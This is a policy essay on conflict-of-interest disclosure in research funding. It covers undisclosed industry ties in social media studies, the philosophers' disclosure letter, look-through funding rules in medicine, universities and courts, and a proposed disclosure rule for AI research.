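They found ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% showed any link to a company in the authors' affiliations, the competing-interest statement or the acknowledgments. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% (about 95) had a tie. With a sample of this size, each percentage could be off by six or seven points, which is too little to change the overall finding. The researchers found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

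How serious this is depends partly on whether the journals required authors to declare these ties. The most common tie was joint work with company employees. An author who once wrote a paper with somebody at Microsoft could honestly fail to see that as a competing interest in a study of Twitter. The researchers counted it because a study of one platform can affect its competitors, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. Some readers will find that too strict. But confusion about joint work can't explain most of the missing disclosures, because papers that disclosed a link and papers that didn't had a similar mix of ties, so authors seem to have left out funding about as readily as joint work.

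The study also missed many ties. For academics who had edited the papers, the researchers could compare the public record with CVs. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor showed up in published papers or lists of awards. Meta accounted for 61% of the missing years and Google for 32%. The 14% figure is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%, but even at 25%, three-quarters of the funded years would be missing from the public record.

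Much of the missing money probably went to people whom the researchers had already linked to a company in some other way, because companies concentrated their support on a small group. The missing money therefore doesn't imply that the true share of papers with ties is several times higher than 49%. Only 21% of authors had any tie. When the researchers added up each author's years of funding and joint work, counting each company separately, the top 10% of authors had 79% of the total, and one had 33 years.

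Nearly every author with six or more of these papers had a tie to a company. Companies may seek out prominent researchers, or access to a company's data may help researchers become prominent, and the study can't separate the two. Authors with ten years of ties disclosed them in about 58% of their papers, only six percentage points more than those with one year, and the difference could be due to chance.

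### Editors and reviewers

Outside academics edited 167 of the 295 papers. Of these editors, 34% had a tie to one of the companies, and 35% of the papers went to an editor whose tie was recent enough to declare. None of the published papers mentioned these ties, though the editors may have told the journals privately.

Editors are also supposed to step aside when a recent co-author submits a paper. Editors with industry ties handled papers by recent co-authors 11% of the time, while the researchers found no such cases among editors without these ties. However, the 11% is probably only about six papers.

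Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had let the journals name them. Of those, 30% had recent ties, and again the ties did not appear in the published papers.

The researchers estimated that 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. For each paper with no known tie, they assumed two anonymous reviewers who were as likely to have ties as the named ones. If each has a 30% chance of having a tie, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of them does. However, reviewers who volunteer their names may not be typical.

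The researchers' claim that at most a fifth of the papers are likely to be free of "industry influence" is too strong. An editor who wrote a paper with a Google employee three years ago has a tie to Google, but that tie may not have influenced anything. The separate figures of 49% for authors and 35% for editors are more useful than the combined figure to a reader who wants to know how research on a company's products came to be published.

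### What company-linked researchers studied

The researchers grouped the papers by the sources they cited, which produced five topics. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, such as experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how platforms and networks behave. In the other three topics (mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks), they were about as common as in the papers overall.

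This partly fits the suspicion that companies prefer research that blames users over research that blames platforms. But research on mental health could hurt the companies at least as much as research on networks, and it had no shortage of company ties. The study didn't look at findings, so it can't show whether company-linked papers on mental health were more favorable to the platforms than other papers on the subject.

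The misinformation papers received half as many citations each as the papers on platforms, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar citation totals. If company money paid for the extra papers, it helped misinformation get about as much attention from scientists as platforms did, even though each paper was cited less.

The study covers only famous journals, and ties may be rarer or better disclosed elsewhere. The researchers didn't release their data, because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't easily check how they classified each tie. Their own unusually detailed disclosure included conference accommodation that Google and Meta had paid for, a $50,000 Meta grant from which one of them received no money, and Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong. They suggest that independent authors should be just as specific,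 by stating that they have had no funding, employment or joint work with any social media company, instead of using the standard phrase about having no competing interests.

### No such audit of AI safety

Nobody appears to have checked AI safety papers in the same way. Existing counts of AI research show how many authors work for companies or acknowledge funding from them, but not how many failed to declare ties they should have. The social media figures are a poor substitute. Nondisclosure could be rarer in AI safety, because AI papers very often have company employees as authors, which makes those ties obvious, or more common, because conferences have asked for less disclosure than *Science* or *Nature* does.

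Repeating the study with AI companies would also miss many of the ties that matter. The researchers looked for direct links to four companies. A laboratory that depends on grants from a foundation with Anthropic shares would count as independent by that test, and so might one that the AI Safety Fund supports. An audit would have to start from the intermediaries' records. A small one is already possible, because the Frontier Model Forum names the fund's grantees. Somebody could collect those groups' papers and count how many mention the fund and how many mention the companies that paid into it.

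### The philosophers' letter

Most philosophy journals ask authors to disclose very little. O'Connor, a philosopher of science and one of the researchers behind the social media study, wrote an open letter about this with Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego. The letter was circulating by early July 2026, when UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quoted O'Connor as saying that philosophy and industry had grown much closer over the previous five years. AI companies now pay for fellowships, research centres and consulting on AI ethics.

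Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* proposes that every philosophy journal require authors to disclose conflicts that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. It lists jobs, consulting, grants and investments, along with ties that involve no payment, such as unpaid advice, free access to data or models, and "close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies". The requirement would cover the free model access that NSF treats as a gift, and the friendships that connect AI safety groups to AI companies. But it would cover only the author's own ties, so a philosopher with a grant from a foundation would name the foundation and wouldn't have to ask who funds it.

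A few journals already have disclosure rules. Philosophy of Science's *Publishing ethics* requires every author to declare competing interests, including all restricted research funding.

In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender explained that philosophy didn't need conflict-of-interest rules when it received little private money. They compared the present risk to the tobacco industry's funding of research on other causes of disease, and called disclosure an "easy first step (though likely not the last we'll need.)" About 170 people had signed the letter by then, and an editor of *The Journal of Philosophy* replied that the journal would consider it before reopening submissions.

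Few critics objected to disclosure itself. Patrick Lin, a technology ethicist who signed the letter, worried about the burden. Lin doubted that anybody could work out who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips, and suggested starting with what the law or the discipline already expects. O'Connor answered that inconvenience was no reason to ignore industry's attempts to influence the field. Callender added that drug companies used to fly doctors to the Bahamas, so travel can't be exempt in principle. Both sides have a point, and a look-back period like those at *Science* and *Nature* would remove most of the burden. Another commenter proposed that each philosopher keep an up-to-date register that papers could refer to.

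The philosopher Victor Kumar made the fullest case that the letter asks for too much, in Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. Kumar supports disclosure of funding but thinks that including close personal relationships is too broad. The letter also calls for disclosures on papers already in print, which Kumar considers unfair because no such norm existed when authors submitted them. Kumar also thinks that a failure to disclose may deserve a correction but not a retraction. The objection about relationships is the most persuasive, at least against publishing them, since a journal could ask authors to tell the editor about a spouse at OpenAI without printing it. The objection about old papers is weaker, since an author can add a note without admitting wrongdoing.

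Kumar was more worried that disclosure might lead to bans or informal punishment for philosophers who take AI money, since the letter ends by suggesting that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure". Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosing it but also asked O'Connor and Callender what might follow. Callender replied that they were calling for transparency, not for cutting ties, though cutting ties might be right in special cases such as tobacco. As a middle course, Callender mentioned that the University of California accepts tobacco money but gives it a special review.

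Kumar also argued that the letter focuses on the wrong bias. Most philosophical work on AI is critical, and journals and grant committees reward people for finding problems with the technology, so a few enthusiasts with industry money may make the literature more balanced. Kumar thinks the Mellon Foundation, which prioritizes social justice in all its grants, distorts the humanities far more than Google does. Callender answered that the research establishing the link between smoking and cancer had mostly public or non-profit funding, yet a small amount of industry-funded work still had a large effect on politics. This shows that a small share of industry-funded work can have a large effect, but nobody has measured its effect in AI ethics. Kumar's point about Mellon supports extending disclosure to every outside funder, which Kumar acknowledges the letter already recommends. Kumar's essay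 ends by disclosing a grant from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation.

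## Rules in other fields that trace money to its source

AI researchers rarely have to trace their funding past the organisation that paid them. American lawmakers and judges have tried to go further in medicine, university funding and the courts with *look-through rules*, which require someone to name the original source of money as well as the body that paid it out. The results are mixed. The medical rule has put payers' names online since 2014. Universities report the names of their foreign donors, but the government has been slow to publish them. Federal judges drafted a rule for briefs filed by outsiders in appeals, then removed its two strongest parts.

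### Payments to doctors

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010, after Senate investigators found several prominent doctors hiding large payments from drug companies. The Act requires companies to report what they give to doctors, physician assistants, several kinds of senior nurse, and teaching hospitals, so the public doesn't have to rely on a doctor's memory or honesty. It applies to makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies that Medicare and the other main public insurance programmes pay for. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services publishes the reports every year in a database called Open Payments.

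The eCFR's *Reports of payments or other transfers of value to covered recipients* requires companies to report the recipient's name, the amount, the date, the reason for the payment and usually the product it relates to. Companies must report in-kind support as well as cash, whereas NSF's rules exempt gifts of either kind. They can leave out payments below a small threshold ($10 in 2013, and slightly more now) unless those payments add up to more than about $100 a year. They also don't have to count coffee provided at a large conference.

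A company might also pay a doctor through a third party, such as a medical society or a marketing agency. Under the eCFR's *§ 403.902 Definitions*, the company must report this money if it "requires, instructs, directs, or otherwise causes" the third party to give some or all of it to a doctor. The third party can be any person or organisation in any country. Some of the company's sister companies must report too, so the company can't easily avoid the rule by paying through another part of its group.

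When CMS issued the regulations in 2013, it explained the test using donations to medical societies as an example. A society's awards to doctors are indirect payments if a company earmarked its donation for them, but not if the society was free to spend the money as it liked and decided to give the awards itself, even if the company knows about them. In the table's example, a company gives $100,000 to a society of heart specialists, which pays one doctor $20,000 of it.

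| What the company told the society to do | Does the company know who got the $20,000? | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay this doctor | Yes | Yes |
| Fund awards for heart specialists | It finds out the following March | Yes |
| Fund awards for heart specialists | No, and it hasn't avoided finding out | No |
| Nothing | Yes | No |

A company is exempt if it still doesn't know the doctor's name by the end of June in the following year. But the regulations treat "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" as knowledge, so the company can't qualify by asking the society to withhold the list.

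A bigger gap is that the test doesn't cover gifts made without instructions. A company that knows a society well may be able to predict how it will spend the money, so it doesn't need to give instructions. Although the test is clear enough for an honest company to follow, a careful company can avoid the test this way.

### Research payments and delayed publication

Separate reporting rules apply to research payments covered by a written agreement or a research protocol. The company must report the full cost of the work, the name of the study, the institution that received the money and the main investigators. This applies even if the company paid a private clinic or another organisation that the Act doesn't otherwise cover, as long as the money is an indirect payment to a doctor or someone else on the list. For studies done before any human trials, the company can leave out the name of the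 study and the product.

These entries are easy to misread. The database may show the full $2m cost of a trial beside the name of the doctor who led it, although she may have kept none of it. Partly for this reason, CMS lists research separately from consulting fees and meals. The rules also leave out much basic science. A drug company that funds a university laboratory run by a biologist who is not a doctor usually doesn't have to report the payment, because neither the biologist nor the university is on the list of covered recipients.

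Companies can ask CMS to delay publishing payments for research on new products or new uses of existing ones. CMS then waits until regulators approve the product or four years have passed since the payment, whichever comes first. The company still has to report on time, so the government has the information even though the public doesn't. The delay stops rivals from using the database to work out what a company is developing. But a paper may be several years old before readers can look up the payment behind it, and four years would cover several generations of AI models.

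### What publication changed

In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021), Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda followed payments for 16 diabetes drugs to about 50,000 doctors over 29 months. They used states that had already required disclosure to separate the effect of the new federal law from other trends. The law reduced monthly payments by 2% on average. Payments rose significantly for 14% of the pairs of drugs and doctors, and fell least for the doctors who had been getting the most.

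The same three researchers found a clearer effect on prescriptions in an earlier study of Massachusetts, which introduced its own disclosure law in 2009. They compared doctors near the state's borders with doctors just across them, and found that the law reduced prescriptions of statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. However, Massachusetts restricted some gifts to doctors at about the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole reduction.

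Patients seem to have made little use of the database. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) surveyed American adults in 2014 and matched many of them to their doctors. About 65% had recently seen a doctor who had taken industry money, but only 5% of those surveyed knew whether their own doctor had. Members of the team repeated the survey two years later. More people knew that the information was public, but the share who knew about their own doctor had not clearly risen.

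Open Payments has been much more useful to people who check on researchers. In September 2018 The New York Times and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had failed to disclose industry ties in dozens of papers. The database showed that companies had paid him nearly $3.5m in a little over four years, and he resigned within a week of the report.

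The reporters could look up Baselga in a database and compare the payments listed there with the disclosures in his papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues had no such database for social media companies, and the public records they used missed most of the company funding that editors listed on their CVs. The strongest argument for a register of payments may be that authors who leave something out risk being caught, even if few readers ever check it.

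None of these studies measured whether disclosure changed what researchers found. Such a change would also be much harder to detect than a change in prescribing, because doctors write prescriptions every week, which lets a study detect even a small change.

### Foreign money at universities

Since 1986, Section 117 of the Higher Education Act has required American universities that receive large sums from abroad to report them to the federal government. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Reporting Deadline for Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965* (2026), a university must report any foreign source whose gifts and contracts total $250,000 or more in a calendar year. Smaller payments from the same source count toward this total, so a donor can't avoid the threshold by splitting a gift.

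A foreign source can be a government, a company or other body created under foreign law, or a person who isn't an American citizen or national. It can also be an agent acting for any of these, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *Recent Developments in Requirements for Disclosure of Foreign Funding by Universities* (2026). Including agents makes Section 117 a look-through rule. If a Saudi company gives $1m to an American charity and tells it to fund a certain laboratory, the charity is arguably the company's agent and the university should report the gift. If the charity chose the laboratory itself, it probably isn't an agent. The university may also not know that the Saudi company exists, whereas a drug company reporting under the Sunshine Act at least knows what instructions it gave.

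American AI companies fall outside Section 117 because they are incorporated in the United States, even if they have foreign shareholders. Universities had to report the more than $1.1bn they received in 2025 from Qatar, their largest foreign source of money that year. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic, but a university that took $1m from Anthropic would not have to report it unless Anthropic was acting for the fund. A university would have to report $250,000 from Google DeepMind's British company, but not the same sum from Google in California. Basing the rule on where a company is incorporated makes some sense in a law about foreign influence, but it has little to do with who has a stake in the research.

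Universities have often ignored the law. They have reported $67.6bn since 1986, most of it since 2019, when the government began to investigate universities that hadn't reported. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Education announced that universities had reported over 8,300 transactions worth more than $5.2bn for 2025, and that they had reported more than $2bn late between February and December 2025. The department has opened four new investigations since January 2025, including one of Harvard. The government can sue a university to make it comply and recover the cost of doing so. An executive order in April 2025 also put federal research grants at risk, though by April 2026 the department didn't seem to have changed its grant terms to carry out the order.

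### The long wait for donors' names

The department opened a new reporting portal on 2 January 2026, and in February added tools that let anyone sort and search the data. News From The States reported that critics thought the public dashboard lacked key context. Large totals can mislead. Carnegie Mellon received almost $1bn from abroad, more than any other university, but it also runs a campus in Qatar, and funding for a campus is different from funding for a laboratory in Pittsburgh to study a donor's product.

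The portal still left out most donors' names. Universities have had to report these names to the department since 2020, but the department withheld them from the public. In March 2026 an official admitted that the law required the department to let the public inspect the reports, and said, "We're not doing that right now", according to the Washington Examiner's *Education Department to require universities to disclose identities of foreign donors* (2026).

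The department promised to publish every name on 15 July. The day before, it cut the release to 92 foreign organisations already on government lists, and linked each of their payments to a university. It moved the full release to 29 July, then 12 August, then 26 August, each time saying it had "agreed" to wait without saying with whom. Seeklander, in *Report of foreign involvement in U.S. higher education further delayed again*, reported a fourth postponement, to 11 September. Six years after universities began supplying the names, the public had received only those of 92 organisations that the government already considered suspicious. Those names probably matter most for national security, but the public can learn little from them about ordinary company money.

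In March 2025 the House of Representatives passed the DETERRENT Act, which would lower the threshold to $50,000 and remove it entirely for certain "countries of concern". The bill would not cover American companies. By April 2026 the responsible Senate committee had held a hearing on the subject but had not scheduled a vote. The bill will expire in January 2027 if the Senate hasn't passed it by then.

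### Who pays for outside briefs

People and organisations that aren't parties to a lawsuit can send an appeals court an *amicus brief*, or "friend of the court" brief. Judges read these briefs partly because they come from outsiders. If a party to the case has paid for one, the court may be hearing the same side twice, just as a reader might count a company-funded study as independent support for the company.

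Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires an organisation that files a friend-of-the-court brief to disclose whether a party, or a party's lawyer, wrote any of the brief or gave money for it. The organisation must also name anybody else who gave money for the brief, except its own lawyers and members. But the rule does not cover general donations. A group could file a brief supporting a company that supplies most of the group's budget without disclosing that funding.

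Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Hank Johnson, both Democrats, pressed the courts to require more disclosure. In 2024 a committee of judges and lawyers proposed that a group filing an amicus brief disclose any party that, together with its lawyers, had given or pledged at least 25% of the group's annual revenue in the year before the brief. Under this proposal, somebody who wasn't a party could still supply the group's entire budget anonymously.

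The committee received hundreds of comments. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the proposals were a "constitutionally problematic solution to a nonexistent problem" (Heritage Foundation (2025)). Supporters saw the test as an important step, and some wanted to lower the threshold to 10%. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid (2025)) recounts that three members had studied the question in detail. Two favoured the test because a group so dependent on a party would probably be biased towards it, while the third thought groups would evade the test anyway. In April 2025 the full committee voted 5–4 to delete the test. The majority cited the work of checking whether a donor was just above or below the threshold, the strength of the opposition and the lack of a significant problem.

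The last of these reasons is weak, because no rule makes groups reveal general donations from parties, so nobody can count how often parties make them. The point about the line is stronger, because a group might not know until its accounts were complete whether a gift was 24% or 26% of its income, though it could solve that by disclosing any gift close to the line.

### The earmarked gifts

The committee also wanted to close a loophole in the existing rule on disclosing gifts for a particular brief. Because members are exempt, a company that isn't a party can join a trade group, pay for the group's brief the next day and stay anonymous. The draft exempted members only if they had joined at least 12 months earlier. It also exempted gifts of $100 or less, so that a group could fund a brief with many small donations without listing every donor. The committee approved this part unanimously, and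 one opponent of the 25% test described it as a modest change to an existing rule.

The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, approved the package in September 2025 and sent it to the Supreme Court. It could have taken effect in December 2026, but the Conference's executive committee worried that new members might stop paying for briefs if doing so made their membership public. On 10 March 2026 the judges in charge withdrew the whole package (Dever and Eid (2026), *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*). The National Taxpayers Union Foundation celebrated the withdrawal in *U.S. Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* (2026), but acknowledged that the rule had been narrowed to cover only gifts for briefs.

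In April the committee removed the 12-month condition by five votes to one, with one abstention. Eid (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* that members weighed the hostile reaction against the "unclear extent of the problem". A year earlier the committee had called joining a group to avoid disclosure an "easy evasion", and the new draft leaves it just as easy.

The draft still adds some requirements. A group would have to disclose if a party owned or controlled most of it, describe its history and interest in the case, and give the date it was created if it was less than a year old. A court might then question a brief from a group founded three weeks earlier.

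The senior rules committee, the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, approved this version unanimously in June 2026. Its *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) recommended the change to the Judicial Conference for its September session. The Supreme Court must also approve it, and Congress then has several months to block it. Rule changes normally take effect on 1 December, so the old rule will realistically apply until at least December 2027.

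### The case for donor privacy

Opponents of the Rule 29 changes could cite a long line of Supreme Court decisions. In the 1950s Alabama ordered the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over a list of its members in the state. Members whose names had become known had lost their jobs and received threats. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Court ruled that the organisation could keep the list private, because people who fear exposure may not dare to join a group.

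The Court went further in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to send its attorney general the names of their largest donors, which they already reported confidentially to the federal tax authorities. The state said it needed the names to catch fraud. Two conservative organisations sued, with support from groups across the political spectrum, including the American Civil Liberties Union.

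By six votes to three, the Court struck down the requirement for all charities. It held that a state needs an important reason to compel disclosure, and that the rule must be substantially related and narrowly tailored to that reason. The Court accepted that catching fraud was important enough. But California collected donors' names from tens of thousands of charities every year and hardly ever used them in an investigation. It could have waited to ask for them until it suspected wrongdoing. It had also promised to keep the names confidential, but accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms listing them online. The three dissenters argued that many donors don't mind being named, and that anyone who objects should have to show a real risk of reprisals.

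The Washington Legal Foundation (2024) relied on the same freedom of association when it objected to the changes to Rule 29. It argued that the changes had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. *Bonta* did not establish that requirement, since only one justice in the majority would have applied strict scrutiny to every disclosure rule. The foundation also said the 25% test would expose a group's members, but the test applied only to parties in the case and their lawyers.

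Donor privacy is still in dispute. In November 2026 a privacy group told a federal court that even the tax authorities' donor-reporting rule is unconstitutional (Law360's *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told*). If the group wins, the government could lose one of its few records of who funds American charities.

### The reply

Defenders of disclosure can accept *Bonta* and still defend a narrower rule. California's rule failed because the state collected far more names than it used. The Court has often upheld disclosure laws that fit their purpose better, such as those that reveal who pays for election campaigns. The 25% test was about as narrow as such a rule can be, because it covered only a few large payers already publicly named as parties to the case the brief was about.

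It also matters who wants the privacy. A schoolteacher who supported the NAACP in Alabama in 1956 risked her job and perhaps her life. Companies have some right to associate too, but they face much less danger. A company that pays for a study of its own product mostly risks having readers trust the study less, which is the reason for telling them. The Constitution restricts governments, so *Bonta* would not stop a private journal from asking its authors who funds their funders.

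According to Eid's 2025 report, the four members of the Rule 29 committee who wanted to keep the 25% test weren't much impressed by arguments against disclosure from the people who would have to disclose. They thought secrecy ultimately damages trust more than disclosure does, because people feel deceived when a tie comes out later.

In September 2026, the AI companies Amazon and Anthropic, along with Walmart and others, asked the federal courts to tighten disclosure of who finances lawsuits. They complained that these funders operate "in the shadows" (Law360's *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule*). A company being sued wants to know whether an investor is paying for the lawsuit and what that investor hopes to gain, and a reader of AI research could want to know the same about a study.

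### OpenAI's subpoenas

The privacy argument is much stronger when a powerful company demands the names of its critics' donors. In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders and now a competitor, and wanted to know whether he was backing the non-profits.

Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI laws, was one of the seven. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to Calvin's home during dinner, and that OpenAI wanted Calvin's private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone the group had talked to about the company's restructuring, including journalists. Johnston would happily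 have told OpenAI that none of the group's money came from Musk.

OpenAI's reason had some basis. Encode had filed an amicus brief on Musk's side in the lawsuit, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised questions about who was funding Encode. The same questions led to the proposals for Rule 29, but that rule doesn't apply in trial courts, where Encode filed its brief. If an organisation's funders aren't public, an opponent with good lawyers may try to identify them, and may ask for a lot of other information too.

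The demands for conversations with journalists and legislators are harder to defend, because OpenAI didn't need them to find out whether Musk was paying. Even an OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Answering or fighting a subpoena is also a serious expense for a group with a handful of staff, though a minor one for OpenAI.

A general disclosure rule would have required much less of these groups. It would apply to OpenAI's friends as well as its critics, and it could require only names and amounts. If Encode had already published a complete list of its large donors, OpenAI would have found it harder to justify a search through Calvin's messages. But OpenAI would also have learned from the list which donors to pressure. A big foundation can usually withstand that pressure, but an OpenAI engineer who gives $10,000 to a group that criticises the company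 might not.

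## What a disclosure rule for AI research funding would need

A look-through rule has to define when a company's money still counts as the company's after passing through an intermediary. Suppose a company gives money to a foundation and a public programme without giving either any instructions. The foundation then gives $2m to a university laboratory with a budget of $5m, and the programme gives it $1m. Whether the company's name appears in the laboratory's papers depends on which test the rule uses.

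### Three tests on one chain

An earmark test, like the one in the American law on payments to doctors, counts only money that came with an instruction. The company gave no instruction, so the laboratory has nothing to report.

A revenue test requires disclosure of any donor that supplies a large share of an intermediary's income. American judges considered a threshold of 25% for court briefs. The company supplies $10m of the foundation's $50m and $5m of the programme's $25m. Both shares are 20%, so a 25% threshold would again not require disclosure of the company.

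A proportional test assumes that each grant contains the same share of company money as the intermediary's income. Here that share is a fifth, so the company accounts for $0.4m of the foundation's $2m grant and $0.2m of the programme's $1m grant. The total is $0.6m, or 12% of the laboratory's budget.

Nobody can know which dollars reached the laboratory, so the 12% is an accounting convention, but it is the only result here from which a reader would learn that the company was involved. The proportional test works less well if the facts change.

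| What the company does | Earmark test | 25% test | Proportional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives as described, with no instructions | Nothing | Nothing | $0.6m, or 12% of the laboratory's budget |
| Tells the foundation to give the laboratory its $2m | $2m, or 40% | Nothing | $0.6m, or 12% |
| Doubles its gift to the foundation to $20m, with no instructions | Nothing | The company's name, because it supplied a third of the foundation's income | About $0.87m, or 17% |
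| Replaces the foundation with a charity that has an income of $10bn, and tells it to give the laboratory $2m | $2m, or 40% | Nothing | About $0.2m, or 4% |

The earmark test is the simplest to run, because an intermediary only has to keep the letter that came with each gift. It is also the easiest to avoid, since the company can pick a foundation whose plans it already likes, or an executive can explain the company's wishes in person rather than in writing. A charity that runs donor-advised funds could also argue that its donors only recommend grants, so the rule would have to treat a recommendation as an instruction.

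A company can avoid the 25% test by splitting its money between foundations. If the company in the third row sent half of its $20m to a second foundation of the same size, it would supply 20% of each one's income and have nothing to report. The test costs little, since an accountant can check the few largest donors once a year. Using the previous year's accounts would avoid guessing at a share that isn't known until December.

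A company can get around the proportional test by using a very large intermediary. In the last row, only $2,000 of the charity's $2m grant counts as coming from the company that asked for it. This test also takes the most work. Every intermediary has to calculate every interested donor's share each year, and if the money passes through two of them, the second has to rely on the first one's figures. If a company supplied 20% of a foundation's income, and the foundation supplied 20% of a charity's, the company would account for 4% of the charity's grants, assuming both intermediaries had counted correctly.

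A sensible rule would combine the first two tests and use a lower threshold. An intermediary would report earmarked money of any amount from an interested party, and name any interested party that supplied at least 10% of its income. The laboratory would then thank the foundation in its papers and add that the foundation got 20% of its income from the company. The company could still split its gift, but it would need three foundations of this size instead of one to stay under 10%.

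### Who reports, and what they report

The foundation and the public programme should report first, because only they know both who paid them and whom they paid. Each could list its interested donors in the award letter, and the researcher could copy the list into the paper.

A low disclosure threshold makes sense for payments to researchers themselves. The American Economic Association requires authors to disclose financial support totaling $10,000 or more over three years. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public about papers with different conflicts of interest. A $10,000 consulting fee from a company with a stake in the result reduced trust in a paper by 37%, and a $1m fee reduced it by 44%, so readers seem to care much more about whether a tie exists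 than about its size.

In-kind support is hard to price, but readers mostly need to know its terms. In one of the survey's examples, a credit card company supplied the data for a study. Trust fell by 52% if the company could review the results before publication, and rose by 12% or 17% (the paper gives both figures) if it had waived that right. Barrios and colleagues want journals to make these agreements public, except perhaps the payment terms, and to reject papers that the supplier can review for any reason other than confidentiality.

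An AI researcher could state which models a company provided, whether access was free, and whether the company could delay or cut the results. A confidentiality exception would need careful wording. Anthropic removed much of METR's best evidence because it might have helped other AI developers, and a company could give the same reason for removing a lot of embarrassing material.

None of the three tests would detect a funder's shares. If a foundation owned $500m of an AI company's stock but received nothing from the company, every test would put the company's contribution at zero. The rule therefore needs a separate question about the funder's holdings in companies whose products the research is about. Reporting holdings in broad bands, such as $100m to $1bn, would avoid arguments about what a private company is worth.

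Journals' look-back periods of three to five years suit a researcher's own ties, but an intermediary may hold money for much longer. Suppose a company gave a foundation $100m in 2026 and the foundation spent it over ten years. A test based on the previous year's income would not detect the company's money behind the foundation's 2028 grants. The foundation should keep reporting such a gift until all of it is spent.

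No look-back period covers a job the researcher hopes to get. Barrios and colleagues calculate that readers give a paper on executive pay about half its normal value if its author is trying to join a company board. Such hopes could matter a lot in AI, where a few companies do much of the hiring, but an auditor can't check them.

A public register would make the other answers easier to check. It could have an entry for each grant and let anyone search by company. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* lists ties that its search of public data could not detect, including unrestricted gifts, shares, board seats and consulting. A 10% threshold would keep most individual donors out of the register, including an engineer who gives $10,000 to a group that criticises the engineer's employer.

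A disclosure rule also needs someone to audit the answers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog listed more than a thousand people who had received its awards or fellowships, but a database search returned only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, because one counts people and the other counts papers. But an auditor could use such a list to look up each person's papers.

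Researchers doubt that the present system works. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, 95% of economists described their own past disclosures as adequate or mostly adequate, but only 2% said that economists in general disclosed adequately, and another 43% said they mostly did.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Bak-Coleman and colleagues made the most detailed proposals. They want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors about industry ties several times during publication, and to audit old papers. Journals would treat a failure to disclose as an ethical breach, retracting authors' papers and removing reviewers from the pool. A database shared between journals would help people avoid honest mistakes. Retraction seems right for an author who hid a grant received from the company whose product the paper tests, but a correction would be enough for one who forgot to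 disclose an old collaboration.

Some of their proposals go beyond journals. Public funders would use the disclosures to steer money towards independent researchers. Governments might make companies release internal research after some period, or at least describe the experiments they had run. An international panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would report on the evidence about information technology and consider the competing interests behind it.

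In February 2025, Bosten and Kleinberg proposed a much simpler change for the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing. Its code of ethics did not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement, so Bosten and Kleinberg suggested adding a short statement or a checkbox to the submission form. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* had already argued in 2023 that authors in the field should have to list all their funding.

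The Academic Society for Competition Law, whose members often write about large technology companies, updated its disclosure policy in 2025. Members must disclose outside funding, but the society doesn't exclude anyone for having it. Magali Eben and Giorgio Monti, who helped write the policy, told an editor at the University of Chicago publication ProMarket that it also gives guidance on interviews and social media posts.

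None of these proposals would make authors ask where a foundation got its money. The closest model is the declaration in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, which covers social media companies and "their related philanthropic organizations". An AI researcher who used similar wording would have to mention a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, but probably not one from a foundation that merely owned Anthropic shares.

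### What a public funder could require without a new law

A public funder could start by disclosing its own donors. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could state on each Alignment Project award how much of the programme's money came from each company. A funder that pays charities to distribute grants could also require them to name any donors with a stake in the research.

The rule could also require applicants to list gifts and free model access, which NSF currently exempts, and to ask their other funders about interested donors and shareholdings. If a foundation refused to answer, the researcher should be able to report the refusal and still get the grant. Otherwise the laboratory would lose public money because of the foundation's secrecy. The public funder could publish the answers in a register and check a random sample. US agencies can already withhold payments from grantees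 who break the terms of their grants.

Grant conditions bind only people who want the grant, so they wouldn't apply to a laboratory funded entirely by private money. Journals and conferences could fill some of that gap by setting the same rules for papers.

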